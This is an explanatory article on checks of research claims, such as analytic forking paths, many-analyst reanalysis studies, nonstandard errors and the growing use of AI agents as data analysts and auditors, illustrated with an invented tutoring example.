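# Adversarial and Many-Analyst Replication as Checks on Research Claims

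## Research claims, analysis choices and the kinds of independent check

An independent check on a research claim is a test by people, or AI agents, who did not make the claim. The most familiar kind is peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to read a manuscript before publication. Researchers have also developed more demanding checks. Dozens of teams may analyse the same data without seeing each other's work. Scientists who disagree may design an experiment together. Physicists hide the answer from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it, and some funders pay readers for each error they find in a paper. Much of the case for these designs is that scientific claims often depend on analytic choices that published results rarely show, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, a study of AI agents as data analysts.

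### From data to a claim

In an invented example, researchers draw lots to decide which pupils in a school district get a maths tutor. At the end of the year, 200 tutored and 200 untutored pupils sit the same test. The tutored pupils average 63 points and the others 60, so the researchers conclude that tutoring raises scores by about three points. This conclusion is a claim, meaning a single stated finding, with a direction and usually a size, that a later check can support or contradict.

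A reader can easily overlook two things that lie between the test papers and the claim. One is the estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to state this quantity in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. Here it might be the difference between the average score if every pupil in the district were offered a tutor and the average if none were. The effect of attending the sessions is a different estimand, and may well be larger. Two analysts who target different quantities can report different numbers without disagreeing about any fact. If the chance of some event rises from 1% to 2%, one analyst can truthfully report a difference of one percentage point and another an odds ratio of about two. For this reason, Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand before their AI analysts started work on the data.

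A specification is one complete set of choices that leads from the raw data file to a single estimate, such as which pupils to include, how to treat unusual scores and which statistical model to fit.

Researchers usually report an effect size and a standard error with the result. The effect size is how big the difference is, here three points. They often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the standardised effect is 0.2. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would move if the researchers repeated the study with different pupils. For two groups of 200, it is √(15²/200 + 15²/200), or 1.5 points.

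The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.06 to 5.94 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe it as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the statistical model is correct. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but the 95% does not apply to any single interval.

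The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if tutoring had no effect and every other assumption of the model held. Three points is two standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.046. Many fields call anything up to 0.05 "statistically significant". A p-value of 0.046 does not mean that the claim has a 4.6% chance of being false, a point the American Statistical Association stressed in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). It also does not measure the size of an effect. With 180,000 pupils in each group, a useless gain of a tenth of a point would produce the same p-value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret these numbers, found that readers make fewer mistakes when they see estimates with intervals, though many still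 overstate how certain an interval is.

Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation of a p-value assumes nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. This assumption matters more than the others for independent checking. A p-value can be small because the effect is real, or because someone chose which analysis to present based on its small p-value.

### Three forks, eight answers

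A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. The tutoring data contain at least three. Some pupils missed the test, and the analyst can leave them out or fill in a likely score from last year's results. A few handed in nearly blank papers, and the analyst can drop these because they might reflect illness rather than mathematical ability, or keep them because tutoring might affect whether a pupil gives up. The analyst can also adjust for last year's scores, which usually makes the estimate more precise, or compare the plain averages. Three two-way forks make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The invented results below show what they might yield.

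| Absent pupils | Blank papers | Last year's scores | Estimate (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Keep | Ignore | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.046 |
| Leave out | Keep | Adjust | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Leave out | Drop | Ignore | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Leave out | Drop | Adjust | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| Fill in | Keep | Ignore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Fill in | Keep | Adjust | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
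| Fill in | Drop | Ignore | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| Fill in | Drop | Adjust | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

All eight estimates have the same sign, and their average is about 2.1 points. Only the top row is statistically significant, and it also has the largest effect. A paper that reported only that row would contain no false number, but its readers would think the result was stronger and larger than the data as a whole support. The standard error does not reflect this problem because it covers chance variation in which pupils took part, not the choice of row. Running every defensible specification and reporting all the results is called a multiverse analysis, and the spread that arises when different analysts choose different rows is called the nonstandard error. Real studies involve many more choices, and ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 specifications.

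Suppose tutoring has no effect. A single test fixed in advance still has a 5% chance of being significant. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The tests share most of their pupils, so the true figure is between 5% and 34%.

A researcher who ran all eight analyses and hid seven would be fishing, and most researchers can honestly say that they don't do this. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that their p-values can still be invalid. Write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the full set of analysis choices and $T$ for the test statistic. If the researcher fixes the choices beforehand, the test is $T(y;\phi)$. A researcher who fishes runs many tests and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{best}(y))$. Gelman and Loken think that researchers usually report $T(y;\phi(y))$, a single test whose details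 depend on the data, so that other data would have led to a different test that looked just as reasonable. Researchers who work this way have not fished, but they wrongly assume that their p-values are as good as if they had fixed every choice in advance.

Suppose again that tutoring has no effect, and that half the pupils are girls. The researcher looks at the averages, sees that the gap between tutored and untutored pupils is wider among girls, thinks of a good reason why tutoring should help girls most, and runs one test, on the girls. If the gap had been wider among boys, the researcher would have thought of an equally good reason to test the boys. The chance of a significant result is now 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly twice the nominal 5%, even though the researcher ran only one test and did nothing dishonest.

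Gelman and Loken used two 2013 papers from the same psychology journal to argue that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink, and defined the fertile window as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation shifted the politics of single and married women in opposite directions. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the remaining days. Each team found statistically significant results with its own choice of days. Beall and Tracy also combined red and pink, although a pattern in either colour alone would have fitted their theory. Gelman and Loken accepted Beall and Tracy's statement that they had not searched the data for significant results, but argued that the data had still helped determine which statistical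 hypothesis they tested.

Gelman and Loken admit that this argument may seem unfair, since it faults researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw. They reply that a p-value is itself a statement about data that might have occurred, so anyone who relies on it has to consider the analyses that might have followed. A researcher can also answer that a paper should report what turned up, expected or not. They sympathise with that answer, but it gives up the p-value as evidence and leaves an exploratory finding that needs a fresh test. The problem matters when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. A tutoring effect of 15 points, ten standard errors from zero in the top row, would easily survive analysis choices of this kind.

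### What a peer reviewer can and cannot see

*Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026) notes that a single team usually analyses a dataset and publishes one result. Reviewers therefore see only one completed analysis. Two teams could submit identical manuscripts of the tutoring study even if one chose the top row of the table before the test took place and the other chose it after looking at the scores. Even an expert reviewer could not tell which was which, because the difference lies in what each team would have done with other data.

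Wasserstein and Lazar say that readers cannot draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose which to report. A manuscript seldom contains all of this. Reviewers also learn little by asking whether the analysis sounds reasonable, because every row in the table does, and good scientists are skilled at finding explanations that persuade themselves and their reviewers. Reviewers sometimes expose a fragile result by requesting extra analyses, but the authors usually still hold the data and decide how to carry out the request. Preregistration lets reviewers compare the paper with a dated plan that the researchers deposited before seeing the results. It constrains only the choices that the plan specifies, so a plan to "compare tutored and untutored pupils" would allow any of the eight analyses in the table.

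### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Someone who doubts the three-point claim can repeat the work in different ways, and the words for them are easy to confuse.

Reproduction means obtaining the reported numbers again from the same data and analysis. It exposes typing errors, missing files and code that does not do what the paper describes. AI systems have become good at it. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can obtain a published paper's results again when given its data and code. Success rates went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. But reproduction does not reveal whether a result was selected from several analyses, because anyone who reruns the top row gets 3.0 points and 0.046 every time.

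Reanalysis means analysing the same data again, with the analyst's own choices. This is the repeat that can reveal the other seven rows. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is a large example. For one claim from each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data. Reanalysis cannot detect a fault in the data themselves. If the lots happened to put the stronger pupils in the tutored group, that accident affects every analyst's result, and adjusting for last year's scores removes only part of the effect.

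Replication means testing the same claim on new data, here from new pupils. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a companion paper in the same issue of *Nature*, examines replication separately. Replication guards against both a lucky sample and a lucky row, provided that the new team fixes its analysis in advance. It costs the most, and a failure can be hard to interpret because the new pupils or tutors may differ from the old ones in ways that affect the result. Writers outside the specialist literature use the terms loosely. The Anthropic essay, for example, uses both "reproduce" and "replicate" to describe CORE-Bench, which involves only reproduction as defined here.

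### Designs for independent checking

The designs differ in who does the checking and what that person or program can see. The checker's incentives matter as much. A reviewer who gains nothing by finding a mistake may not look hard, and one who is paid per objection may raise too many.

| Design | Who does the checking | What they see | What earns a reward | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
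| Peer review | A few experts whom a journal invites | The finished manuscript | Very little; most reviewers work unpaid | Weak reasoning, unsuitable methods, visible mistakes |
| Many-analysts study | Many teams, working separately | The data and the question, but not each other's answers | Taking part, often through co-authorship, whatever the answer | A result that depends on one team's choices |
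| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers who disagree about the claim | The whole design, before the results exist | A correct prediction, on record in advance | A one-sided test, or excuses after the result |
| Blind analysis | The original team, sometimes alongside parallel teams | The data, but not the true result | A sound analysis, since nobody can aim for an answer | Choices that drift towards the expected answer |
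| Error bounty | A reviewer who works for payment | The paper, with its data and code where available | Each verified error | Errors in code, data, calculation or citation |
| AI analysts | Many runs of a language-model agent | The data, the question and usually the estimand | Whatever the agent's training and prompt favour | Dependence on analysis choices, at low cost |
| AI critic | A language-model agent with instructions to find errors | The finished work, and sometimes a log of every step | Depends on training; ideally real errors, with a penalty for false alarms | Errors, and mismatches between the report and the work behind it |

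The log in the last row has no counterpart in ordinary peer review. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each AI analyst's run, including all code and intermediate output. Such an auditor can see the analyses that the analyst tried and abandoned, which human teams seldom record and journals almost never receive.

AI has made the matter urgent because it now carries out a good deal of research itself. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*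 (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the share was below 1% in February. The estimate is based on about 15,000 sampled tasks, rated by Claude models. An agent can run all eight tutoring specifications, and a thousand more, in the time a human analyst needs to clean the file. Bertran and colleagues conclude that when defensible analyses are so easy to produce, evidence becomes abundant and open to selective reporting. A sceptic can also use an agent to run the other seven specifications.

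## Giving one dataset to many teams of analysts

A many-analysts study of the tutoring data would show which of the eight rows qualified analysts choose on their own, and it might reveal a ninth.

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) traces the multi-analyst approach to 1857, when the Royal Asiatic Society wanted to know whether scholars had really deciphered ancient Assyrian. The society asked four of them to independently translate an inscription they had not seen before. Their translations matched almost perfectly, which would hardly have happened if they had been guessing.

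### How the design works

The number of analysts needed depends on the aim. One extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. Aczel and colleagues cite two papers in the journal *Surgery* that used the same dataset to test whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after keyhole removal of the appendix. One found that it did and the other that it did not, because they included different patients, measured different outcomes and adjusted for different factors. Measuring how widely answers vary takes many more analysts.

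The largest project of this kind is *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, which Aczel and Szaszi also led.

The organisers first choose a claim. Here they started from a stratified random sample of 600 articles that SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, had drawn from about 30,000 articles in 62 journals. Each claim had to state a direction, use conceptual rather than statistical language and correspond to exactly one test in the paper. They also cut loaded words, so that "dramatically increased" became "increased". They excluded papers whose data they could not obtain, or whose numbers SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce, and stopped when they had 100 eligible papers.

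The project then advertised for analysts on social media, at conferences and on mailing lists. Of the 1,141 researchers who signed up, fewer than half completed a reanalysis. Analysts picked studies close to their expertise. Most received $100 per reanalysis, and they became co-authors if their work passed review, whatever they concluded.

The organisers then had to decide how much to tell the analysts. Aczel and colleagues advise stating the research question without revealing which analysis the organisers prefer or what they expect to find. It is harder to decide whether to show analysts the original paper. Hiding it would make their decisions more independent, but many papers mix theory with analysis, so blacking out the analysis may also remove what a newcomer needs to understand the claim. The organisers of the 2026 project gave analysts everything and accepted the risk that some would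 follow the published analysis.

Each analyst worked alone and had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. They received the second task only after submitting that conclusion, and it asked them to produce one statistical result for comparison with one result in the original paper. The organisers never told analysts which statistical model to use, but if the paper contained one regression with exclusions and another without, they told analysts which to match.

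Other volunteers then rated a subset of the analyses, usually for $10 each. They judged whether researchers in the field would accept the method and whether the conclusion followed from the result. They worked from a description of the analysis and did not check that the code matched it, so a coding error could go unnoticed.

Finally, the organisers put the results on a common scale, Cohen's *d*, which is another name for the standardised effect. If an analyst reports only a *t*-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, the organisers can calculate *d* from it. For two equal groups with $N$ people in total, $d = 2t/\sqrt{N}$. In the tutoring example, this gives 2 × 2/√400 = 0.2, the same value as before.

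Some of the difference between two converted results can come from the conversion itself. In the second row of the tutoring table, the estimate is 2.0 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. Adjusting for last year's scores also cut the standard error to 1.2, so *t* is 1.67 and the formula gives 0.17 instead. The organisers could not convert some results, including those from logistic regressions.

### Red cards and skin tone

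*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, by Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), made the design well known. They asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Their data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees those players had met during their careers, for a total of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs.

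Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, completed the project. They first worked separately, then commented on each other's methods without seeing the results, and then had a chance to revise. The organisers expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players at the darkest end of the scale than for those at the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and nine found no significant effect in either direction.

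That range makes the disagreement look wider than it was. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise. The 95% interval around 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66. But teams with the same estimate could still disagree about whether it was significant. Two teams estimated 1.28, and the result was significant for the one with an interval from 1.04 to 1.57 but not for the one with an interval from 0.77 to 2.13. The teams' choices affected the standard error as well as the estimate. For example, they differed in how they accounted for players and referees each appearing in many pairs.

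The teams also disagreed about what to adjust for, using 21 different sets of control variables. Every team adjusted for the number of games, but the player's position was the only other variable used in more than half of the analyses. One team leader noticed that adjusting for league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. The data listed each player's club at the time the organisers obtained the records, which was often not his club when he was sent off, so the analysts argued over whether to use it. The organisers asked the ten teams that had adjusted for league or club to rerun their models without those variables, and let each team decide which version to keep.

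Silberzahn and colleagues found no simple explanation for the spread. Among the nine teams with the most statistical experience, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, but the estimates were about equally scattered in both groups. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for teams whose methods their peers rated higher and 1.28 for the rest. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results, at 0.14. But with 29 teams, the interval around that correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so the study could easily have missed a moderate influence.

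### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Brain imaging involves a longer chain of choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. fMRI uses changes in blood oxygen to track brain activity. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses. For each, they answered yes or no to whether activity in a named brain region was related to some feature of the task, such as the size of the possible gain. The organisers told the teams to work as they would in their own laboratories. All but one had published fMRI research before.

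No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams answered yes. For three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. Across the nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split.

The teams' statistical maps agreed much better than their yes-or-no answers. An fMRI analysis produces a map with a number for each of the thousands of small cubes, or voxels, in the image. The number measures how closely activity in that voxel follows, say, the possible gain. The analyst then sets a threshold high enough that chance would rarely push any voxel above it, and answers yes if voxels in the named region pass. Suppose the threshold is 3.1, and the highest value in the region is 3.3 on one team's map and 2.9 on another's. One team would report an effect and the other would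 not, even though their maps could be nearly identical across the whole brain.

For every hypothesis, a large group of teams produced similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85. Teams within such a group still gave different answers. In one group with similar maps for the first hypothesis, 38% of teams said yes and the rest said no.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suspected that the teams had used different thresholds or drawn the regions differently. They applied one threshold and one set of boundaries to every team's maps, and the answers varied about as much as before. The differences must therefore have come from earlier steps, which barely changed the overall pattern but could push a region across the threshold. The smoothness of the map, meaning how similar neighbouring voxels are, was most strongly linked to the answer, and teams with smoother maps answered yes more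 often. Mistakes also played a part. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to the other teams' maps, and four of these seven had failed to separate the effect of the possible gain from general activity during the task.

Combining the maps recovered information that the yes-or-no answers had lost. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled them statistically, the evidence supported four of the hypotheses, although a majority of teams had supported only one. Many teams had apparently found the same weak signal just short of their threshold. Pooling usually treats every analysis as valid. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a follow-up that used maps from 55 of the teams, makes that assumption explicitly, but the four faulty models show how it can fail.

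The disagreement surprised people in the field. Before the results came out, researchers could bet on the share of teams that would say yes to each hypothesis. Traders who had analysed the data expected about 60% on average and outsiders expected 69%, but the true average was below a third.

### One hundred published claims

Other groups ran similar studies on topics as different as finance and immigration. One possible objection is that the organisers all picked their own cases. Someone who wants to show that analysts disagree will choose a messy dataset and a loosely worded question, and the result may reveal little about ordinary research. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* sampled published studies at random to address this objection. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

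| Test of agreement with the original study | What the organisers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reanalyst reached the same conclusion | 504 reanalyses | 74% |
| The reanalyst found no effect or could not tell | 504 reanalyses | 24% |
| The reanalyst found the opposite effect | 504 reanalyses | 2% |
| Every reanalyst of the claim reached the same conclusion | 100 claims | 34% |
| The effect size fell within 0.05 *d* of the original | 396 effect sizes | 34% |
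| The effect size fell within 0.20 *d* of the original | 396 effect sizes | 57% |
| Every effect size for the study fell within 0.05 *d* | 95 studies | 5% |

The figure of 34% appears twice by coincidence. In the first task, analysts gave a verdict without having to match any number, and 34 of the 100 claims had the support of everyone who reanalysed them. In the second task, about a third of individual effect sizes were close to the published one. A claim can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, five analysts might all agree that tutoring helps but put the gain anywhere between one point and six.

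Unanimous agreement becomes less likely with each added analyst. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, independently of the others, all five would agree with it on only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up to reanalysis better than others. For 80 of the 100 claims, more than half of the reanalysts agreed with the original authors.

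The effect-size figures depend just as much on the standard. In the tutoring example, a tolerance of 0.05 is three-quarters of a point, so only two of the other seven rows would count as matching the published 3.0. A tolerance of 0.20, or three points, would count all seven as matches, but it would also count an effect of zero as a match. When the organisers defined the tolerance as a percentage of the original effect, from 5% to 20%, the share of studies that passed changed little.

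Reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects. Excluding extreme values above 5, the average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. The organisers suggest that the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts leaned towards small ones, or both. The sampling may also have contributed, because SCORE had picked claims backed by a statistically significant result, which tends to favour cases like the top row of the tutoring table.

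These numbers do not support the most alarming accounts of the study. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law said in its press release that the analysts' conclusions were "completely different" from those of the original researchers, but three-quarters of them were the same. In the same release, Aczel says the results do not cast doubt on the credibility of earlier research. He thinks the problem is that a single analysis makes a finding look more certain than it is.

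The random sample suggests that, contrary to the sceptic's objection, the early studies were not unusual. In the soccer study, 69% of teams found a significant effect, close to the 74% of reanalyses that supported the original conclusion in the random sample. The comparison is rough because the soccer teams had no earlier result to agree with. If anything, the selection of claims favoured agreement. The organisers had already dropped papers whose claims they could not tie to one test and papers that had failed a reproduction, so the analysts never saw some of the messiest cases.

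A claim in conceptual language leaves each analyst to decide what to measure, but the organisers say they could not test in a controlled way how much of the disagreement comes from this vagueness. The second task suggests that vagueness may not explain all of it. Where a paper contained several relevant analyses, the analysts were told which data, exclusions or measures to use, yet only a third of all the effect sizes came within 0.05 of the original.

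### Which claims held up better

Reanalysts supported claims from experiments more often than claims from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental studies and for less than a third of the observational ones. Individual reanalyses were also 13 percentage points more likely to support the original conclusion if the study was an experiment. The organisers explain that experimenters control how the data arise and work with fewer variables, so analysts have fewer choices to make. The tutoring study assigned tutors by lot, so simply comparing averages is defensible. If parents had chosen whether to hire a tutor, every analyst would have had to decide which differences between families to adjust for, and how. But the project ran no significance tests on any of these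 patterns, and the organisers present this one as a hypothesis for later work.

Statistical expertise made no visible difference. Analysts rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and those with high ratings departed from the original results about as often as those with lower ratings. But most analysts rated themselves near the top, so there were few self-described beginners for comparison. Peer ratings also showed no clear benefit from higher quality, as conclusions were slightly more likely to hold up in analyses rated medium quality than in those rated high quality, though that difference may be noise.

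Large samples did not help either. More pupils in the tutoring study would not tell an analyst whether to drop the blank papers.

The organisers caution that five analysts per claim cannot cover every defensible analysis, so the true spread may be wider. They also note that analysts who had read the original paper may have stayed close to it, inflating agreement, while others may have looked for something new to report, lowering it. The project also cannot separate equally good choices from poor ones, whether the reanalysts or the original authors made them. Nobody knows whether the reanalysts' work was better or worse than the original work, which had passed through a different kind of review.

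### Starting from the authors' own code

In the same month, *Nature* published a second large project with a different design. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports checks on 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, organised the project. Much of the work began at "replication games", one-day events at which teams of three to five specialists check a recent paper in their subfield. Each team chooses its paper from a short list about three weeks ahead and studies the authors' data and code before the day. Teams spent an average of 13 working days on a paper.

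The teams first tried to reproduce the published claims, and more than 85% passed. They fixed broken file paths and added missing software packages without counting these problems as failures. They then changed parts of the analysis, and 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The rate was 78% when teams used a different set of control variables, 64% when they used a different sample and 45% when they measured the outcome differently, though the last figure rests on only 96 tests.

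Working from the code, the teams also found errors in about a quarter of the papers, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled treatment variables. Not all of these errors affected the conclusions. Brodeur also found that the original test statistics bunched just above the threshold for significance, a common sign that researchers or journals favour significant results. The reanalyses showed no such bunching.

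The 72% is close to the 74% from the hundred-claim project, but they measure different things. In the hundred-claim project, each analyst built an analysis from scratch, and 74% judged that their results supported the claim as stated in words. In Brodeur's project, teams kept most of the original analysis and changed part of it, and 72% of the resulting estimates still had the same sign and a p-value below 0.05. One paper could supply dozens of these estimates, so papers with many tests count for more. Changing part of an analysis should also move the result less than starting again, which may be why the median reanalysis in Brodeur's project gave 99% of the published effect, while effects shrank in the hundred-claim project.

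The samples also differ. The hundred claims came from articles published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. Brodeur's papers appeared in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and most of those journals employ an editor to check that the code runs. The teams usually chose their own papers. Brodeur describes the sample as very selective and the reproduction rate as a possible upper bound. The hundred claims have no comparable rate because the organisers removed papers that failed reproduction before the analysts began.

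The projects also seem to disagree about expertise. Brodeur's project asked six independent groups of analysts whether experience mattered, and the result was that more experienced teams found lower robustness. The difference between the projects may lie in the task. An analyst choosing one good analysis can draw on experience without moving towards or away from the published answer, while someone looking for the weak point in another person's code needs to know where weak points usually are. Brodeur likens the experienced reproducer to a detective with a trained eye. If that is right, the 72% would have been lower had every paper gone to a highly experienced team.

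## What the spread between analysts measures

The nonstandard error measures how much an estimate would vary if different researchers analysed the same pupils, whereas the standard error measures variation from sampling. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) chose the name in *Nonstandard Errors* because this variation exists only where a field lacks a standard way to do the analysis. If every researcher made the same analytic choices, the nonstandard error would be zero, however noisy the data.

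They write the estimate of team $j$ as

$$X_j = e_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the average answer the team's method would give over many fresh samples, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the sampling error, the difference between the team's answer on this sample and that average. The standard error is the typical size of $\varepsilon_j$. The nonstandard error reflects how much the $e_j$ differ between teams.

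### Five teams and the tutoring data

Suppose five teams analyse the tutoring data, and each picks a different one of the eight rows in the earlier table.

| Team | Estimate (points) | Standard error | Standard error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| E | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.21 |

The estimates average 2.08 points, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The squared standard errors average 1.66, which corresponds to a typical standard error of 1.29. Adding the two variances gives a total uncertainty of √(1.66 + 0.65²), or about 1.44 points, which is about 12% larger than the standard error alone. This is the uncertainty for someone who reads one team's paper, chosen at random.

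The sum is valid only if each team calculated its standard error correctly, all five teams estimated the same quantity, and the teams are a fair sample of the analysts who might have done the work.

The least obvious assumption is that the teams' sampling errors are closely correlated. If the lots favoured the tutored group by two points, all five estimates would be about two points too high, but the gaps between them would stay the same, so the spread would reflect only the teams' methods. If each team had tested its own pupils, the spread would already include sampling error, and adding sampling error again would count it twice. Independent errors of this size would typically scatter the estimates by about 1.29 points even if the methods were equivalent. The actual scatter of 0.65 points is consistent with teams sharing most of their pupils. Some teams drop pupils whom others keep, so 0.65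 slightly overstates the differences due to method.

Averaging the five estimates would cut the between-team variance to a fifth. It would hardly reduce the sampling error, even with a hundred more analysts, because all the teams use data from the same 400 pupils.

Menkveld and colleagues measure the spread with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. In the example, the middle half runs from 1.7 to 2.4, so the interquartile range is 0.7. If team A had misplaced a decimal point and reported 30, the standard deviation would rise from 0.65 to 12.6, while the interquartile range would still be 0.7.

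### A finance experiment with 164 teams

Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams the same 720 million trade records for a European stock-index future, covering 2002 to 2018, and asked them to estimate six yearly trends. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year.

The middle half of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so multiplying the median standard error by 1.35 makes it comparable to the nonstandard error. The table gives the converted figure for all six questions.

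| Yearly trend in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error | Median standard error × 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Realised bid-ask spread, a measure of trading costs | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realised bid-ask spread on clients' orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
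| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

The choice of team therefore mattered about as much as sampling error, from roughly 0.6 times as much for two of the questions to twice as much for market efficiency. Before seeing the results, the teams predicted the standard deviation of the estimates, with a chance to win $300 for a good guess, and their predictions were 72% too low on average. For five of the six questions, most teams' predictions were still too low after the organisers trimmed the extreme estimates, so a failure to anticipate a few outliers does not explain the error.

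The experiment then tested whether feedback brings analysts' estimates closer together. Each team received comments from two of 34 outside evaluators and could revise its work. Next, it read the five highest-rated papers, anonymized, and could revise again. Finally, it could submit any estimate it now believed, without supporting code. Over the whole process, the nonstandard error fell by 47%, and the gap between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles fell by 68%.

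Menkveld and colleagues call this encouraging, but it is unclear whether the later answers were better. Every team went through the same stages, so no comparison group revised its analysis without feedback. The last two stages also let teams copy a highly rated paper, and copying narrows the spread whether or not that paper is right.

### Seventy-three teams and one question about immigration

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find what caused the spread. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about whether government should provide things like pensions, health care and housing. As measures of immigration, they received the immigrant share of the population and the yearly net change in that share.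 Every team submitted a plan before running its models, and every researcher whose team finished became a co-author, whatever the team found.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams gave a separate verdict for each measure of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

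The organisers then read every team's models and recorded 166 features of the analyses and the analysts. They kept the 107 that at least three teams shared and searched for the combination that best predicted the estimates. Research design accounted for 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. In total, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained, as did 82.4% of the variance between teams' average results.

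The 95% is "unexplained" only in the sense that the recorded choices, entered into a regression mostly one at a time, did not predict it. Every difference between two estimates must still come from some difference in the analysis, because running the same code on the same data gives the same number.

Choices can fail this test even if they matter a great deal in combination. Suppose that dropping the blank papers raised the tutoring estimate by one point when the analyst left out absent pupils, but lowered it by one point when the analyst filled in their scores. The average effect of dropping the papers would be zero, and a regression with only a separate term for each choice could explain none of the variance produced by their interaction.

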